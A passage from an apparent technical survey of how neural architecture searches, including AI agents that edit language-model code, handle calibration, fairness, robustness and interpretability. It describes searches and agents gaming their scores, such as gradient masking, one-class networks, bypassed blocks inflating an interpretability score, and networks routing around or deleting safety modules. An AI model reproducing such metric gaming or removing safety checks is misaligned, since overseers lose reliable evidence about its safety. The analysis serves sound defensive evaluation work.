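Tao, Zhu and colleagues (2023), in *A Benchmark Study on Calibration*, measured calibration in 117,702 trained networks. These covered the same 6,466 layouts as Jung and colleagues and 32,768 width variants of a single layout, each trained on three datasets. Among layouts with over 90% accuracy on CIFAR-10, the more accurate ones were also better calibrated, but there was no such pattern across all the layouts. Since a search usually ends up among the accurate designs, the pattern among those designs is the most encouraging result for a property that was not scored during the search.

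A layout's calibration on one dataset doesn't reliably carry over to another. Calibration rankings on CIFAR-10 were only weakly related to those on CIFAR-100, even though both are sets of small photos. Between CIFAR-10 and a small version of ImageNet, the calibration rankings of the 1,000 most accurate layouts were negatively correlated. On the small ImageNet, which is harder, calibration error also rose from 3% to 8% as the networks in one series grew wider. If wider networks are also more accurate, as they usually are, a search for accuracy would pick the worse-calibrated ones.

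Calibration is easy to adjust after training. Temperature scaling divides all of a network's scores by one number, chosen on held-out images, which changes the network's confidence but not its answers. Tao and colleagues found almost no correlation between layouts' calibration rankings before and after this adjustment, so choosing a layout for its raw calibration is of little use if engineers will adjust the network anyway. Engineers would still need to repeat the adjustment after every search, because the right number depends on the network.

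### Fairness

In face recognition, a common measure of unfairness is rank disparity. For each photo, count how many photos of other people the network places closer to it than the nearest photo of the same person. That count is the photo's rank, and a rank of zero means a correct match. The disparity is the difference between the average ranks of two groups:

$$\big|\,\overline{\text{rank}}_{\text{men}} - \overline{\text{rank}}_{\text{women}}\,\big|$$

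With average ranks of 0.3 for men and 0.8 for women, for example, the disparity is 0.5.

In *Rethinking Bias Mitigation*, Dooley, Dickerson and colleagues (2022) measured error and disparity for 29 existing architectures before running their own search. They trained each one several times with different loss functions and optimizers, for 355 runs in total on two sets of celebrity photos. Among networks with an error below 30%, the correlation between error and disparity was 0.113 on CelebA and 0.291 on VGGFace2, so a network's low error is a weak predictor of its fairness.

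Part of this weak correlation may be noise. When Dooley and colleagues retrained the leading networks three times, some gave widely varying results. The loss functions and optimizers also differed between runs, so architecture explains only part of the variation in disparity.

Error and disparity have to converge at very low error, because a network that matches every photo correctly gives every photo a rank of zero and so has zero disparity. This probably helps explain why the most accurate networks on VGGFace2 also had low disparity. Ten networks had an error below 5% on VGGFace2, compared with three on CelebA, where low error did not go with low disparity.

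Other definitions of fairness conflict with accuracy even in a perfect network. Das and Dooley (2023), in *Fairer and More Accurate Tabular Models Through NAS*, studied networks that predict income and reoffending from tables of personal data. One of their measures of fairness is the difference between two groups in how often the network predicts a given outcome. If 30% of men and 11% of women in the data have high incomes, a network that makes no mistakes has a difference of 19 percentage points. It could only reduce that difference by making mistakes, so a search for accuracy will tend to work against this kind of fairness.

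Das and Dooley first tried 100 random combinations of layout and training settings for each type of network. The fairness measure varied about twice as much as accuracy, with standard deviations above 5.1 and 2.3 points respectively, and some choices shifted the fairness measure by as much as 40 points. They then compared a search that scored only accuracy with one that also scored fairness. The accuracy-only search sometimes found slightly more accurate networks, but they were much less fair. It also tuned settings such as the learning rate, so we can't tell from the study how much of the unfairness came from the layouts it chose.

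## Searches that include a safety property as an objective or a constraint

When a search scores a safety property along with accuracy, a part that would otherwise lower a design's score or leave it unchanged can raise it, so the search is more likely to keep that part. But the search then needs a rule for trading accuracy against safety, and different rules can select different designs from the same candidates.

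### Weighted sums, thresholds and Pareto fronts

Suppose a search has found three designs. Robustness here is the percentage of attacked images that a design still classifies correctly.

| Design | Accuracy | Robustness |
|---|---|---|
| A | 95.0 | 40 |
| B | 94.2 | 50 |
| C | 93.0 | 52 |

A **weighted sum** combines the two numbers into one score:

$$\max_a \; \text{Acc}(a) + \lambda \, \text{Rob}(a)$$

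The weight $\lambda$ is the number of accuracy points that one point of robustness is worth. B beats A when $94.2 + 50\lambda > 95.0 + 40\lambda$, which means $\lambda > 0.08$. So A wins below 0.08, B wins between 0.08 and 0.6, and C wins above 0.6.

Engineers rarely know the right weight in advance. Carmichael, Moon and Jacobs (2021), in *Learning Interpretable Models Through Multi-Objective NAS*, add that weighted sums work poorly when objectives have very different scales and tend to return similar designs. Weighted sums can also miss good compromises. If we add a design D with accuracy 94.5 and robustness 44, no other design beats it on both measures. But D's weighted sum exceeds A's only when $\lambda > 0.125$ and B's only when $\lambda < 0.05$, so no weight selects D.

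A **threshold** turns robustness into a constraint:

$$\max_a \; \text{Acc}(a) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \text{Rob}(a) \ge r$$

With a floor of $r = 45$, A and D fail, and B wins because it is more accurate than C. With a floor of 42, D wins. No gain in accuracy can make up for missing the floor, which is what a hospital would usually want from a safety requirement. However, robustness above the floor doesn't count, so the winner will often be only slightly more robust than required. For example, a design with accuracy 94.6 and robustness 45.1 would beat B.

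The third option is to compute the **Pareto front** and let people choose from it. One design dominates another if it is at least as good on every objective and better on at least one. The front contains the designs that no other design dominates, here all four. A design with accuracy 93.5 and robustness 48 would be left out because B is better on both. Many searches use the evolutionary algorithm NSGA-II, which favors designs on the front. Among those, it favors the ones with few close neighbors, so that people have varied options.

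The front gets less useful as objectives are added. Among 100 designs with unrelated scores, about 5 are on the front with two objectives and about 28 with four. Gambella, Pittorino and Roveri (2026), in *HERCULES*, a survey of search methods, describe a combined rule that limits the choice by putting a floor under each objective:

$$\max_a \; \big(\text{Acc}(a), \text{Rob}(a)\big) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \text{Acc}(a) > \bar{A}, \;\; \text{Rob}(a) > \bar{R}$$

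Floors of 93.5 for accuracy and 42 for robustness would leave the hospital to choose between B and D.

### A module that the search cannot edit

Engineers can also keep a safety module outside the search space, so that the search cannot alter or delete it. Whether the module still works depends on the rest of the network, which the search continues to change.

The network can route around the module. Suppose the module turns features $h$ into $m(h)$, and the search adds a skip connection, so that the next layer computes

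$$W_1\, m(h) + W_2\, h$$

If $W_2 h$ is enough for a good score, training can shrink $W_1$ to nearly zero. The module still runs on every scan but no longer affects the answer. Requiring every path to pass through the module prevents this, but unwanted information can still travel through the module itself, as leakage in concept bottlenecks shows.

The hospital's detector has a different weakness because the search can change the detector's input features. If the engineers freeze the detector's weights and the search redesigns the layers below it, the same weights are applied to features with different meanings. If the score rewards the network for answering more scans, training can also make the detector useless by shifting the features until its output is above the threshold for every scan.

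A separate detector that reads the scan itself avoids both problems, but it may work well only on the old classifier's errors. Suppose the old classifier made 100 errors on a test set and the detector caught 80 of them. The new classifier makes 80 errors, 40 of them on the same scans as before. If the detector catches 80% of the repeated errors and 10% of the new ones, it catches 36 of the 80, or 45%. The new classifier makes fewer errors, but the number the detector misses rises from 20 to 44.

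Engineers can test whether the finished network uses a fixed module by replacing the module's output with a constant and checking whether the network's behavior changes.

### Searching for fairer face recognition

After finding that error predicted fairness poorly among existing networks, Dooley and colleagues searched for architectures with both low error and high fairness. They started from Dual Path Networks, the most accurate of the 29 architectures they had tested, and replaced its repeating block with three operations, each chosen from nine, which gives $9^3 = 729$ layouts. The search also covered the loss function, the optimizer and the learning rate. It used a model of past results to select the next candidates, and it stopped training weak ones after 25 passes through the data instead of 100.

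On the CelebA photos, the search found three networks with errors of 3.2% to 4.1% and rank disparities of 2.0 to 2.3. All three had lower error and lower disparity than every existing network with an error below 10%. The gain was smaller on VGGFace2, where the searched network was slightly fairer than the best Dual Path Network (a disparity of 0.23 compared with 0.27) but slightly less accurate (an error of 3.66% compared with 3.56%).

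The search also tuned the training settings, so these results don't show how much of the improvement came from the architecture. There is a hint that the networks process faces differently. Dooley and colleagues trained a small classifier to predict gender from the last layer's features, and it was right 70% of the time for the searched VGGFace2 network and 86% to 91% for Dual Path Networks.

The fairness that a search finds can also be easy to lose. One standard remedy for bias deliberately mislabels some training photos of the group that the network recognizes better. On one of the three CelebA networks, this cut disparity from 2.18 to 0.03 but raised error from 3.25% to 5.20%. On another, it raised disparity from 2.27 to 5.46 and error from 4.14% to 12.27%. The two layouts differ in only one of their three operations.

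In *MoENAS*, Mecharbat, Marchisio and colleagues (2025) searched for networks small enough to run on phones and cameras. They first tested how well 12 existing networks detect whether a photo contains a person. Average accuracy fell from 85.0% for the lightest of ten skin tones to 70.9% for the darkest, and larger versions of a network tended to be more accurate but less fair.

Their search took one of these designs and replaced a layer in each of its nine blocks with up to eight "experts", alternative layers that the network chooses from for each piece of the image. It varied only the number of experts per block, which allows $8^9$, or about 134 million, designs. The search optimized for accuracy, fairness across skin tones, accuracy in poor light and a small gap between validation and test accuracy, and it limited model size. The resulting network cut the gap between skin tones from 14.09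 to 5.60 points and raised accuracy by 4.02 points, with only about 0.4 million more weights than the average existing network.

One step in this method could make the network less fair. After the search, Mecharbat and colleagues shrink the network by removing its least-used experts. An expert that mainly handles an uncommon group of people would rarely be used, so it would be among the first removed. Removal stops if performance falls below a set level, but this protects the group only if the performance measure includes fairness.

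### Searching for robustness

*Towards Accurate and Robust Architectures via Neural Architecture Search* presents ARNAS, a version of DARTS with two changes. ARNAS lets the cells near the network's output differ from the earlier ones, and it recalculates the weight on robustness at every step instead of keeping it fixed.

Let $\theta$ be the gradient of the ordinary loss with respect to the architecture and $\bar\theta$ the gradient of the loss on attacked images, multiplied by a constant. ARNAS moves downhill along $\gamma\theta + (1-\gamma)\bar\theta$, where

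$$\gamma = \frac{(\bar\theta - \theta)^{\top}\bar\theta}{\|\theta - \bar\theta\|^2}$$

limited to the range from 0 to 1. Take $\theta = (1, 0)$ and $\bar\theta = (-1, 2)$, which partly conflict. Adding them with equal weights gives $(0, 2)$, a direction that lowers the loss under attack but leaves the ordinary loss unchanged. The formula gives $\gamma = 0.75$ and the direction $(0.5, 0.5)$, which lowers both losses at the same rate. If the gradients point in exactly opposite directions, the combination is zero and the architecture stays where it is.

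The paper compares the result with hand-designed networks, P-DARTS (a successor to DARTS that optimizes only for accuracy) and earlier robustness searches. Every network was trained on attacked images. AutoAttack, the strongest test used, combines several attacks, adjusts its step sizes automatically and includes one attack that doesn't use the network's gradients.

| Network | How the design was chosen | No attack | One-step attack | PGD, 20 steps | AutoAttack |
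|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | By hand | 84.09% | 54.64% | 45.86% | 43.22% |
| DenseNet-121 | By hand | 85.95% | 58.46% | 50.49% | 47.46% |
| P-DARTS | Accuracy | 85.37% | 59.12% | 51.32% | 48.52% |
| DSRNA | Bounds on robustness | 80.93% | 54.49% | 49.11% | 44.87% |
| RACL | Estimated Lipschitz constant | 83.97% | 59.29% | 52.13% | 48.59% |
| AdvRush | Smoothness of the loss | 85.59% | 59.98% | 52.76% | 49.28% |
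| ABanditNAS | Dropping operations unlikely to add robustness | 90.64% | 81.31% | 50.51% | 16.03% |
| ARNAS | Loss with and without attack | 85.92% | 62.45% | 55.87% | 52.66% |

ARNAS did best under AutoAttack, but after the same training, the P-DARTS design, chosen only for accuracy, was about as robust as the one from RACL and more robust than the one from DSRNA, which was also the smallest network. Ou, Xie and colleagues (2022) offer an explanation in *Differentiable Search of Accurate and Robust Architectures*, an earlier version of the ARNAS work. They argue that Lipschitz estimates and measures of smoothness, which are indirect measures of accuracy under attack, are inaccurate.

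ARNAS outperforms P-DARTS, but its network needs 1.27 billion operations per image, 2.3 times as many, and the paper infers that the extra computation contributes to the robustness. Much of the improvement also came from the redesigned search space. With the usual space, the search produced a network with 83.16% ordinary accuracy and 51.82% accuracy under PGD, compared with 85.92% and 55.87% with the new one. Within the new space, recalculating the weight at each step raised ordinary accuracy by only 0.88 points.

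Robust designs are often large. Gambella and colleagues cite a standard pair of hand-designed networks in which the larger has 3.27 times as many weights but only about 5% better accuracy under attack. *RoCo-NAS*, by Geraeinejad, Sinaei and colleagues, scored designs on accuracy, computation and robustness together, and its most compact robust designs were still up to eight times the size of those from a search without robustness. The researchers also compared one network from each search, choosing two that needed nearly the same amount of computation, to separate the effect of layout from that of size. Under a weak PGD attack, the network from the robustness search kept 56.56% accuracy and the other kept 50.96%. Layout therefore seems to matter by itself, though this is a single pair.

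Pang and colleagues suggest biasing the search toward deeper cells with fewer skip connections, which did better in their tests on hand-modified DARTS cells. This takes less computation than scoring candidates for robustness. To get deeper cells, the search can train candidates for longer before evaluating them, for example five steps instead of one. To get fewer skip connections, it can multiply their share by a number below 1. If a skip connection has a 75% share and a convolution 25%, multiplying the first by 0.3 gives 22.5%, so the search picks the convolution.

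The extra training makes the search slower, and Pang and colleagues report lower model performance in addition to the greater vulnerability to false labels. A strong penalty on skip connections could also remove the residual links that the best DARTS designs rely on.

### Searching for interpretability

Interpretability is harder to score, since what counts as understandable depends on who is asking. Carmichael and colleagues used a measure that they call introspectability. For each class of image, they average the activity of every unit in the network. They then compare these averages for every pair of classes:

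$$\frac{1}{\binom{N}{2}} \sum_{c<k} D\big(\bar\Phi^{(c)}, \bar\Phi^{(k)}\big)$$

Here $N$ is the number of classes, $\bar\Phi^{(c)}$ is the average activity for class $c$, and $D$ is the cosine distance, which is 0 when two patterns point the same way and 1 when they are at right angles. A high score means the network uses clearly different patterns for different classes, such as cats and trucks.

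They ran NSGA-II in the same search space that Jung and colleagues studied, once for accuracy alone and once for both accuracy and introspectability. With the second objective, the highest introspectability on CIFAR-10 rose from 0.328 to 0.552, and the best accuracy stayed about the same, at 87.7% and 87.9%. However, the most accurate network and the most introspectable one were different designs. Along the Pareto front, more accurate networks had more convolutions and more introspectable ones had more pooling. The two objectives conflicted more on harder image datasets.

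Carmichael and colleagues then tested whether the score helps find mislabeled images. They mislabeled 20% of the images and ranked images by how far the network's activity was from the usual pattern for the labeled class. Among the fifth of images ranked farthest from the pattern, a network with high introspectability had about a 20% higher detection rate than one with low introspectability. This is useful for cleaning up a dataset, but the ranking relies on the same distances that the search had maximized, so the result is little evidence that a person would understand the network's decisions any better.

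The measure is also easy to cheat, as they acknowledge. Someone with access to the model could add blocks after the final layer and bypass them with a skip connection, so that the blocks affect the score but not the answers. Suppose two classes produce identical activity, a single 1 each, for a distance of 0. Adding a bypassed block whose activity is $(10, 0)$ for one class and $(0, 10)$ for the other raises the distance to 0.99. Their search couldn't do this because it could change only the operations inside a cell, but an agent that freely edits code could.

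### Passing the test without having the property

The main objection to including safety in a search's score is that the search optimizes a measurement, and a design can do well on the measurement without being safe. ABanditNAS, for example, looks like the best network in the robustness table under a one-step attack, where it classified 81.31% of images correctly, about 19 points more than ARNAS. Under AutoAttack, which is stronger, it classified only 16.03% correctly.

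Gradient masking is the usual reason a network appears more robust than it is. A one-step attack follows the gradient of the loss at the original image. If the loss is shaped like a staircase, the gradient on each flat part is close to zero and gives the attacker no useful direction, even though a small change to the image may be enough to cause a wrong answer. Ou and colleagues warn that gradient masking gives a false sense of security because it blocks particular attacks without making the network more robust.

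*NERO-Net* shows how a search can end up relying on a weak test for good reasons. It evolved image classifiers with ordinary training, so that any robustness would come from the layout. Under those conditions, strong attacks reduce almost every candidate to nearly zero, which leaves the search with no differences to select on. It therefore used the one-step attack and scored each candidate by

$$F = \frac{17\,C A}{C + 16 A}$$

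where $C$ is ordinary accuracy and $A$ is the share of correctly classified images that stay correct under attack.

In early trials, some candidates raised their scores by favoring a single class. A network that labels every image "cat" gets 10% of CIFAR-10 right, and no attack changes its output, so $C = 0.1$, $A = 1$ and $F = 0.106$. A network with 80% accuracy that keeps only 0.5% of its correct labels under attack has $F = 0.077$. The researchers added a constraint that rejects any network that assigns more than 90% of images to one class.

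The search met its objective. With full training, the best evolved design kept 47.88% of its correct answers under the one-step attack, compared with 39.73% for the hand-selected starting design. Under 20-step PGD, they kept 0.13% and 0.00%. After training on attacked images, the evolved design did worse than the starting design under AutoAttack, 40.40% against 47.13%. The evolved design has eight times as many weights, and the paper suggests that it needed a different training recipe. It did better, 70.98% against 60.79%, under attacks that limit the total change to the image, which the search had never tested.

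Similarly, a design can do well on one fairness measure and badly on another. *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026) notes that the achievable trade-offs between fairness and accuracy depend heavily on the fairness measure used. Dooley and colleagues compared designs from three search methods on five fairness measures. The design from their chosen method was the most accurate and had the lowest rank disparity, but it came last on a measure based on the ratio between the groups' errors.

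Mecharbat and colleagues use the same photos to guide their search and to report its results. They describe one set of photos for training and validation and another, FACET, for testing, but their search objectives include test accuracy and fairness across FACET's ten skin tones. Some of the drop from 14.09 to 5.60 points may therefore come from picking designs that happened to suit the FACET photos.

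Chance alone can make the winning design look more robust than it is. If a search compares 100 equally robust designs and each measurement has a standard deviation of 2 points, the highest score will be about 5 points too high on average. Testing the winner on fresh images removes that error. It doesn't expose gradient masking, because a network that resists a one-step attack on one set of images will probably resist it on another, so the test also needs a different attack.

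### How well the results transfer

Several searches found networks that also resisted attacks the search hadn't optimized for. ARNAS used a seven-step PGD attack during the search, and the network it found kept its lead under AutoAttack. It also resisted attacks developed on other networks, which don't depend on its own gradients. It was 78.39% accurate on images designed to fool ABanditNAS, while ABanditNAS was 67.80% accurate on images designed to fool ARNAS. Geraeinejad and colleagues scored robustness with 9,791 attacked images, prepared in advance against four older networks. In the comparison at equal computation, the resulting design was also ahead under a different attack, Carlini–Wagner, by 33.78% to 26.55%.

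Results on other datasets were more mixed. The researchers retrained the ARNAS design on three other image sets, and on two of them it was more robust than the alternatives they tried. On Tiny-ImageNet, it kept 50.00% accuracy under the one-step attack, close to its 54.18% without an attack, and the paper presents this as a breakthrough. Under PGD, though, its accuracy fell to 21.49%, below both P-DARTS (22.74%) and a hand-designed network (24.83%). This large gap between accuracy under the one-step attack and under PGD resembles the ABanditNAS result.

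Dooley and colleagues tested their networks on six other sets of faces without retraining them. The searched networks were more accurate than the existing ones on all six, though this doesn't show that they were also fairer. A more relevant test used photos labeled by race and by age, neither of which the search had considered, and the searched networks were fairer on all five measures. This is the best evidence that a search can find something more general than a good score on one test, although all of it concerns face recognition.

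A robustness measure that covers more attacks or attack strengths is harder to satisfy by accident. The survey *Evolutionary Computation for Trustworthy AI* (2026) describes MORAS, a search that scores robustness to several attacks, and Gambella and colleagues describe another that covers a range of attack strengths. But broader testing takes more computation. *ProARD* (2025) avoids attacking every candidate by training a small network to predict robustness from the architecture. The predictor learned from 2,000 designs, all tested with the same 20-step PGD attack, so the search can miss weaknesses that this attack doesn't reveal, and it is also affected by the predictor's own errors.

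One practical arrangement is to use a test that needs little compute during the search, stronger and adaptive attacks on the finalists, and a final test that hasn't influenced any earlier choice. This arrangement also works for searches over the code around a language model, if they score safety. The final test needs a margin for noise. With a floor of 45 and a standard deviation of 2 points, a design whose true robustness is 43 passes 16% of the time. Raising the floor to 47 cuts that to about 2%, and a design with a true robustness of 50 still passes 93% of the time.

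Engineers also have to avoid repeating the last test on different designs until one passes. If they test ten designs, each with a true robustness of 43, against the original floor of 45, there is an 82% chance that at least one will pass.

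## Language-model architectures designed by AI agents

In the past two years, AI agents have begun to design parts of language models by editing code. They can rewrite or delete anything in that code, rather than choosing from a fixed list of operations. The searches described here scored designs on language ability and efficiency, but not on any safety property.

### ASI-Arch, from idea to finished design

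*Neural Architecture Discovery via Autonomous Evolution* (Xu, Liu et al., 2025) describes ASI-Arch, a group of AI agents that ran 1,773 experiments to find better forms of linear attention. Standard attention compares every token (a word or part of a word) with all the earlier ones, so the computation required grows with the square of the text's length. Linear attention instead keeps a fixed-size memory and updates it at each token.

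The agents started from DeltaNet, a hand-designed network whose memory is a matrix $S$. Each token supplies a key $k$, which works like an address, and a value $v$ to store there:

$$S_t = S_{t-1} + \beta_t\,(v_t - S_{t-1}k_t)\,k_t^{\top}$$

The product $S_{t-1}k_t$ is what the memory already returns for the key $k_t$, so the update stores only the correction, scaled by $\beta_t$. The rule leaves many choices open, such as what to forget and whether to add a second memory.

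Each round of ASI-Arch starts from one of the ten best designs so far, with four others from the top 50 as references. An agent reads their code and results, along with notes drawn from about 100 papers on linear attention, and writes a new layer and a rationale. The system checks whether the idea is new and the code is sound. It then trains a small model, passes any error log to a debugging agent, and scores the result. Another agent compares the design with its parent and siblings, infers which change caused the difference in results, and saves the analysis for later rounds.

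An agent can rewrite the whole attention layer but not the rest of the model. Its instructions list what every edit must preserve, including the layer's name, its inputs and outputs, and computation that grows more slowly than the square of the text's length. The instructions also call for removing or reworking existing features to prevent bloat. An agent following them would therefore have a reason to delete parts that don't affect the score, including any safety module that nobody had put on the list. A search that scored only accuracy would keep or lose such parts by chance.

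The score, or fitness, has three equal parts:

$$\text{fitness} = \frac{1}{3}\Big[\sigma(\Delta_{\text{loss}}) + \sigma(\Delta_{\text{benchmark}}) + \text{judge}\Big]$$

The first two terms measure improvement over DeltaNet in training loss and in benchmark results. The function $\sigma$ maps each improvement to a value between 0 and 1 and levels off for large ones. For the third term, a language model rates the design from 1 to 10 on its complexity, efficiency, elegance and novelty, and the system rescales that rating to the range 0 to 1.

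Suppose a design gets 0.8 for loss, 0.7 for benchmarks and a rating of 7 from the judge, which rescales to 0.67, giving a fitness of 0.72. If a safety module makes the code more complex and the rating drops to 6, fitness falls to 0.69, even though the model predicts text as well as before. The judge's rating also gained influence as the search went on, because the other two terms flattened out. Engineers could reverse this effect by telling the judge to value the module, but the rating would still be an opinion rather than a test of whether the module works.

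### From small trials to large models

ASI-Arch tested designs in three stages, each with larger models than the last.

| Model size | Training text | Designs |
|---|---|---|
| 20 million weights | 1 billion tokens | 1,773 experiments, of which 1,350 beat DeltaNet and passed the filters |
| 340 million weights | 1 billion tokens | About 150 tested, 105 selected |
| 1.3 billion weights | 15 billion tokens | 5 tested |

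The best of the final five averaged 52.01% over 14 tests, compared with 51.04% for DeltaNet and 51.38% for Mamba2, the strongest hand-designed competitor.

The small trials roughly predicted later results. Among the 105 selected designs, the one with the highest benchmark average at 20 million weights (40.69%) scored below most of the others at 340 million. The top design at 340 million had scored 37.03% in its small trial, barely ahead of the 36.60% for Gated DeltaNet, another hand-designed baseline. Each small trial used at most 500 questions per benchmark, and that sample size alone gives an average over seven benchmarks a standard error of about 0.8 points.

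To find out which components recur, Xu and colleagues had a language model extract more than 5,000 mentions of components from the agents' rationales. The best designs concentrated on gates, which control how much of a signal passes, and convolutions. They rarely used exotic ideas such as mechanisms borrowed from physics. However, counting mentions can't show how much a component contributes. In the DARTS space, retraining showed that many operations in the best networks made no measurable difference.

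A language model also classified where each component came from. Of the components in the 105 designs, it traced 48.6% to the notes on human papers, 44.8% to the agents' own experiments and 6.6% to original ideas. A search like this is therefore unlikely to produce a safety mechanism that appears in neither the starting design nor the notes. Adding notes on safety papers would be easy to try.

Agents can also apply what they learn in one search to other networks. ASI-Arch condensed the patterns in its 105 designs into rules and applied them to three other families of network, improving average accuracy by 0.14 to 2.05 points. If the rules called for removing some type of component, networks in the other families could lose it too.

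### Checking that a design does not look ahead

If a coding mistake breaks causality by letting a layer see the next token, the model can copy that token, which lowers the loss. A search that selects for low loss will favor such designs, so causality is harder to preserve than a component that doesn't affect the loss.

ASI-Arch instructs its agents to keep the code causal, and a checking agent reviews each new layer. The system also discards any design whose training loss is more than 10% below DeltaNet's, on the assumption that such a low loss probably comes from a leak of information from later tokens.

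The loss filter would miss a small leak. DeltaNet finished its small trial with a loss of 4.575, so the filter rejects only designs with a loss below about 4.117. The lowest loss among the 105 selected designs was 4.307. A design whose leak lowered the loss by 7%, to 4.255, would pass the filter and appear better than all of them.

The designs that reached 340 million weights therefore faced a separate test. The system changes tokens late in a text and verifies that the network's internal states at earlier positions stay the same:

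$$h_t(x_1, \dots, x_t, x_{t+1}, \dots, x_T) = h_t(x_1, \dots, x_t, x'_{t+1}, \dots, x'_T)$$

Here $h_t$ is the internal state at position $t$, and the primes mark the changed tokens. The test needs no labeled data and little compute, and a low loss doesn't offset a failure. It checks survival in function because it measures what the network does, not whether the code contains a mask. It can still miss a leak that occurs only in texts that weren't tested, for example at the boundary between two of the chunks in which these layers process text.

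General-purpose agent searches often fail to meet such requirements. With the same language model and 120 attempts each, ASI-Arch produced a trained design that met the architecture requirements 37.4% of the time, and OpenEvolve, a general program for evolving code, did so 8.3% of the time. The failures include ordinary bugs as well as violations of causality.

Few safety properties have a test this simple. Testing the hospital's detector takes a trained classifier and a set of scans that it gets wrong. (A limit on opaque serial depth would be closer to causality, since engineers can calculate it from the layout.)

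### Floors that keep a path open

Several of ASI-Arch's best designs send information along parallel paths, such as a short-range convolution and the DeltaNet memory, and learn a gate that mixes them. A typical gate gives each path a share, and the shares add up to 1, as in the DARTS mixture. A path with a share of 0.001 contributes almost nothing. It also learns very slowly, because the training signal that reaches its weights is multiplied by the same 0.001, so a path that falls behind early may never recover.

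Two of the five finalists, HierGateNet and AdaMultiPathGateNet, contain a floor that stops this. One simple way to build one, with $K$ paths and a minimum share of $\varepsilon$, is

$$\tilde{p}_k = \varepsilon + (1 - K\varepsilon)\,p_k$$

With four paths and a floor of 0.05, a share of 0.001 becomes 0.0508, and the four shares still add up to 1. AdaMultiPathGateNet also penalizes the gate for concentrating on one path. Five other designs among the 105 have "floor" in their names.

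The agents added floors (minimum gate values) to protect paths that help the model predict text. Engineers could do the same for a safety module whose output the network mixes with other signals, but the floor would need to be fixed, whereas HierGateNet's floors are learned. A floor would keep the gate from closing, though the next layer could still learn to ignore the module. It wouldn't protect a detector with a separate output, because that output isn't part of any mixture.

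It is also unclear how much the floors helped. HierGateNet averaged 51.79%, but AdaMultiPathGateNet averaged only 51.11%, just above DeltaNet. The best finalist, FusionGatedFIRNet, avoids the problem differently, by giving each path its own gate so that opening one doesn't close another.

### The same agents with one objective and with three

ASI-Arch ran its main search with a single scoring formula, so it can't show how the choice of objective changes the designs. *Building AI Research Teams for Autonomous Discovery of Linear Attention Architectures* (Liu, An and colleagues, 2026) tests this. It uses 16 agents, all running on OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, each with a background in a different field, such as Bayesian filtering or data compression. In each of 80 rounds, one agent proposes a change to the memory of GDN2, a successor to Gated DeltaNet. Two reviewers assess the proposal, another agent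 writes the code, and the system trains a model with about 150 million weights.

The main search scored each design by its average improvement over GDN2 on three measures:

$$U = \frac{1}{3}\left(\frac{L_0 - L}{s_L} + \frac{Q - Q_0}{s_Q} + \frac{R - R_0}{s_R}\right)$$

$L$ is the loss on two collections of text, $Q$ is accuracy on common-sense questions, and $R$ is accuracy at retrieving a fact buried in a long text. The zeros mark GDN2's results, and each $s$ scales its measure so that the three are comparable. A second search used the same kind of team and the same budget but scored only the loss. The table shows the winners' results in a later, fuller evaluation, where lower perplexity is better.

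| Measure | GDN2 | Winner, loss only | Winner, three objectives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity on WikiText | 34.93 | 34.59 | 33.84 |
| Perplexity on LAMBADA | 54.74 | 46.40 | 52.33 |
| Retrieval accuracy | 25.79% | 26.73% | 29.76% |
| Common-sense accuracy | 43.60% | 42.25% | 43.29% |

The loss-only search did much better on LAMBADA, which tests prediction of the last word of a passage, and worse on everything else. But an unscored ability didn't necessarily decline. Retrieval rose slightly above GDN2's level even when the search didn't score it, though by less than when it did.

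Common-sense accuracy fell by 1.35 points, but most of the drop comes from one of the eight tests. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, GDN2 scored 62.17% and the loss-only winner 55.23%. A model can score about 62% on BoolQ by answering yes every time, so GDN2's lead may not reflect any understanding. Without BoolQ, the two winners average 40.4% and 40.6%, and GDN2 averages 40.9%. The experiment also ran each search only once, so it is decent evidence that the objective influences the design but weak evidence that leaving common sense out of the objective damaged the design.

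Liu and colleagues suggest that loss is a poor guide to such abilities because it averages over many tokens, and only a few of them determine whether an answer is right. The same problem would affect safety. If one token in 10,000 determines whether a model complies with a harmful request, and the loss on that token rises from 0.1 to 3, the average loss rises by only about 0.0003, which would be too small for a search to detect.

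Including an ability in the score didn't fully solve the problem either, because the search's own test greatly overstated the small winning model's retrieval ability. During the search, the three-objective winner, Context-First DeltaNet, raised retrieval from 28.91% to 50.00%, but the fuller evaluation found a rise from 25.79% to only 29.76%. The search used a quicker test that gives the model the first token of the answer and checks only the rest, while the fuller test requires the model to write the whole answer. On the easiest retrieval task, with texts of about 4,000 tokens, the winner scored 98.44% on the quick test and 1.00% on the full one, while GDN2 scored 25.00% and 19.20%. A version of the winning design with 1.3 billion weights scored 99.60% on the same full test, so the failure disappeared at a larger scale.

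The team also used a mild safeguard against trading one ability for another. Agents saw a summary that ranked designs in the top five only if they stayed within set tolerances of GDN2, including a drop of no more than 0.2 points in common-sense accuracy. The search measured that accuracy on 2,048 questions, so 0.2 points is about four questions, far less than chance variation. The winning design passed with a gain of 0.15 points but scored 0.31 points below GDN2 on the full set. A hospital that wanted to limit the decline in its detector would need a looser tolerance or many more test scans.

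### What speed limits do to a safety module

Liu and colleagues reject any design whose training step takes at least 1.2 times as long as GDN2's, and they check again at each quarter of the training run. ASI-Arch stops runs that train more than twice as slowly as DeltaNet. Both limits save compute and exclude impractical designs, and they apply regardless of what the extra time is used for.

A safety module that adds 25% to the training time would exceed the stricter limit of 20% even if it worked perfectly. One that adds 15% would pass but leave only 5 percentage points for all other improvements. Starting from a design that already has the module doesn't remove the pressure to drop it. Say a step takes 100 milliseconds without the module and 115 with it. The limit is then 138 milliseconds, and dropping the module raises the time available for everything else from 123 milliseconds to 138.

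The pressure matters if designs can use the extra time to raise their scores, and ASI-Arch's results suggest they can. At 1.3 billion weights, its five finalists used 42% to 99% more memory than DeltaNet and took 1.21 to 1.48 times as long to train on each token. A limit of 1.2 times DeltaNet's training time at that size would have excluded all five.

Liu and colleagues also give every design the same total computation for training, so a design that needs more per token trains on fewer tokens. GDN2 trains on 13.53 billion tokens. A module that added 10% to its computation per token would cut that to 12.30 billion, and the model would probably predict text a little worse. The computation count leaves out small operations such as normalization and simple gates, so a very light module would not reduce the number of training tokens. Neither the count nor the time limit includes a filter that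 runs only after deployment.

If engineers require the module in every candidate, it slows all of them equally and no design can gain by dropping it. They could also leave the module's running time out of the measurement. Either way, they still have to test that the module works.

### AIRA, Composer and ASI-Evolve

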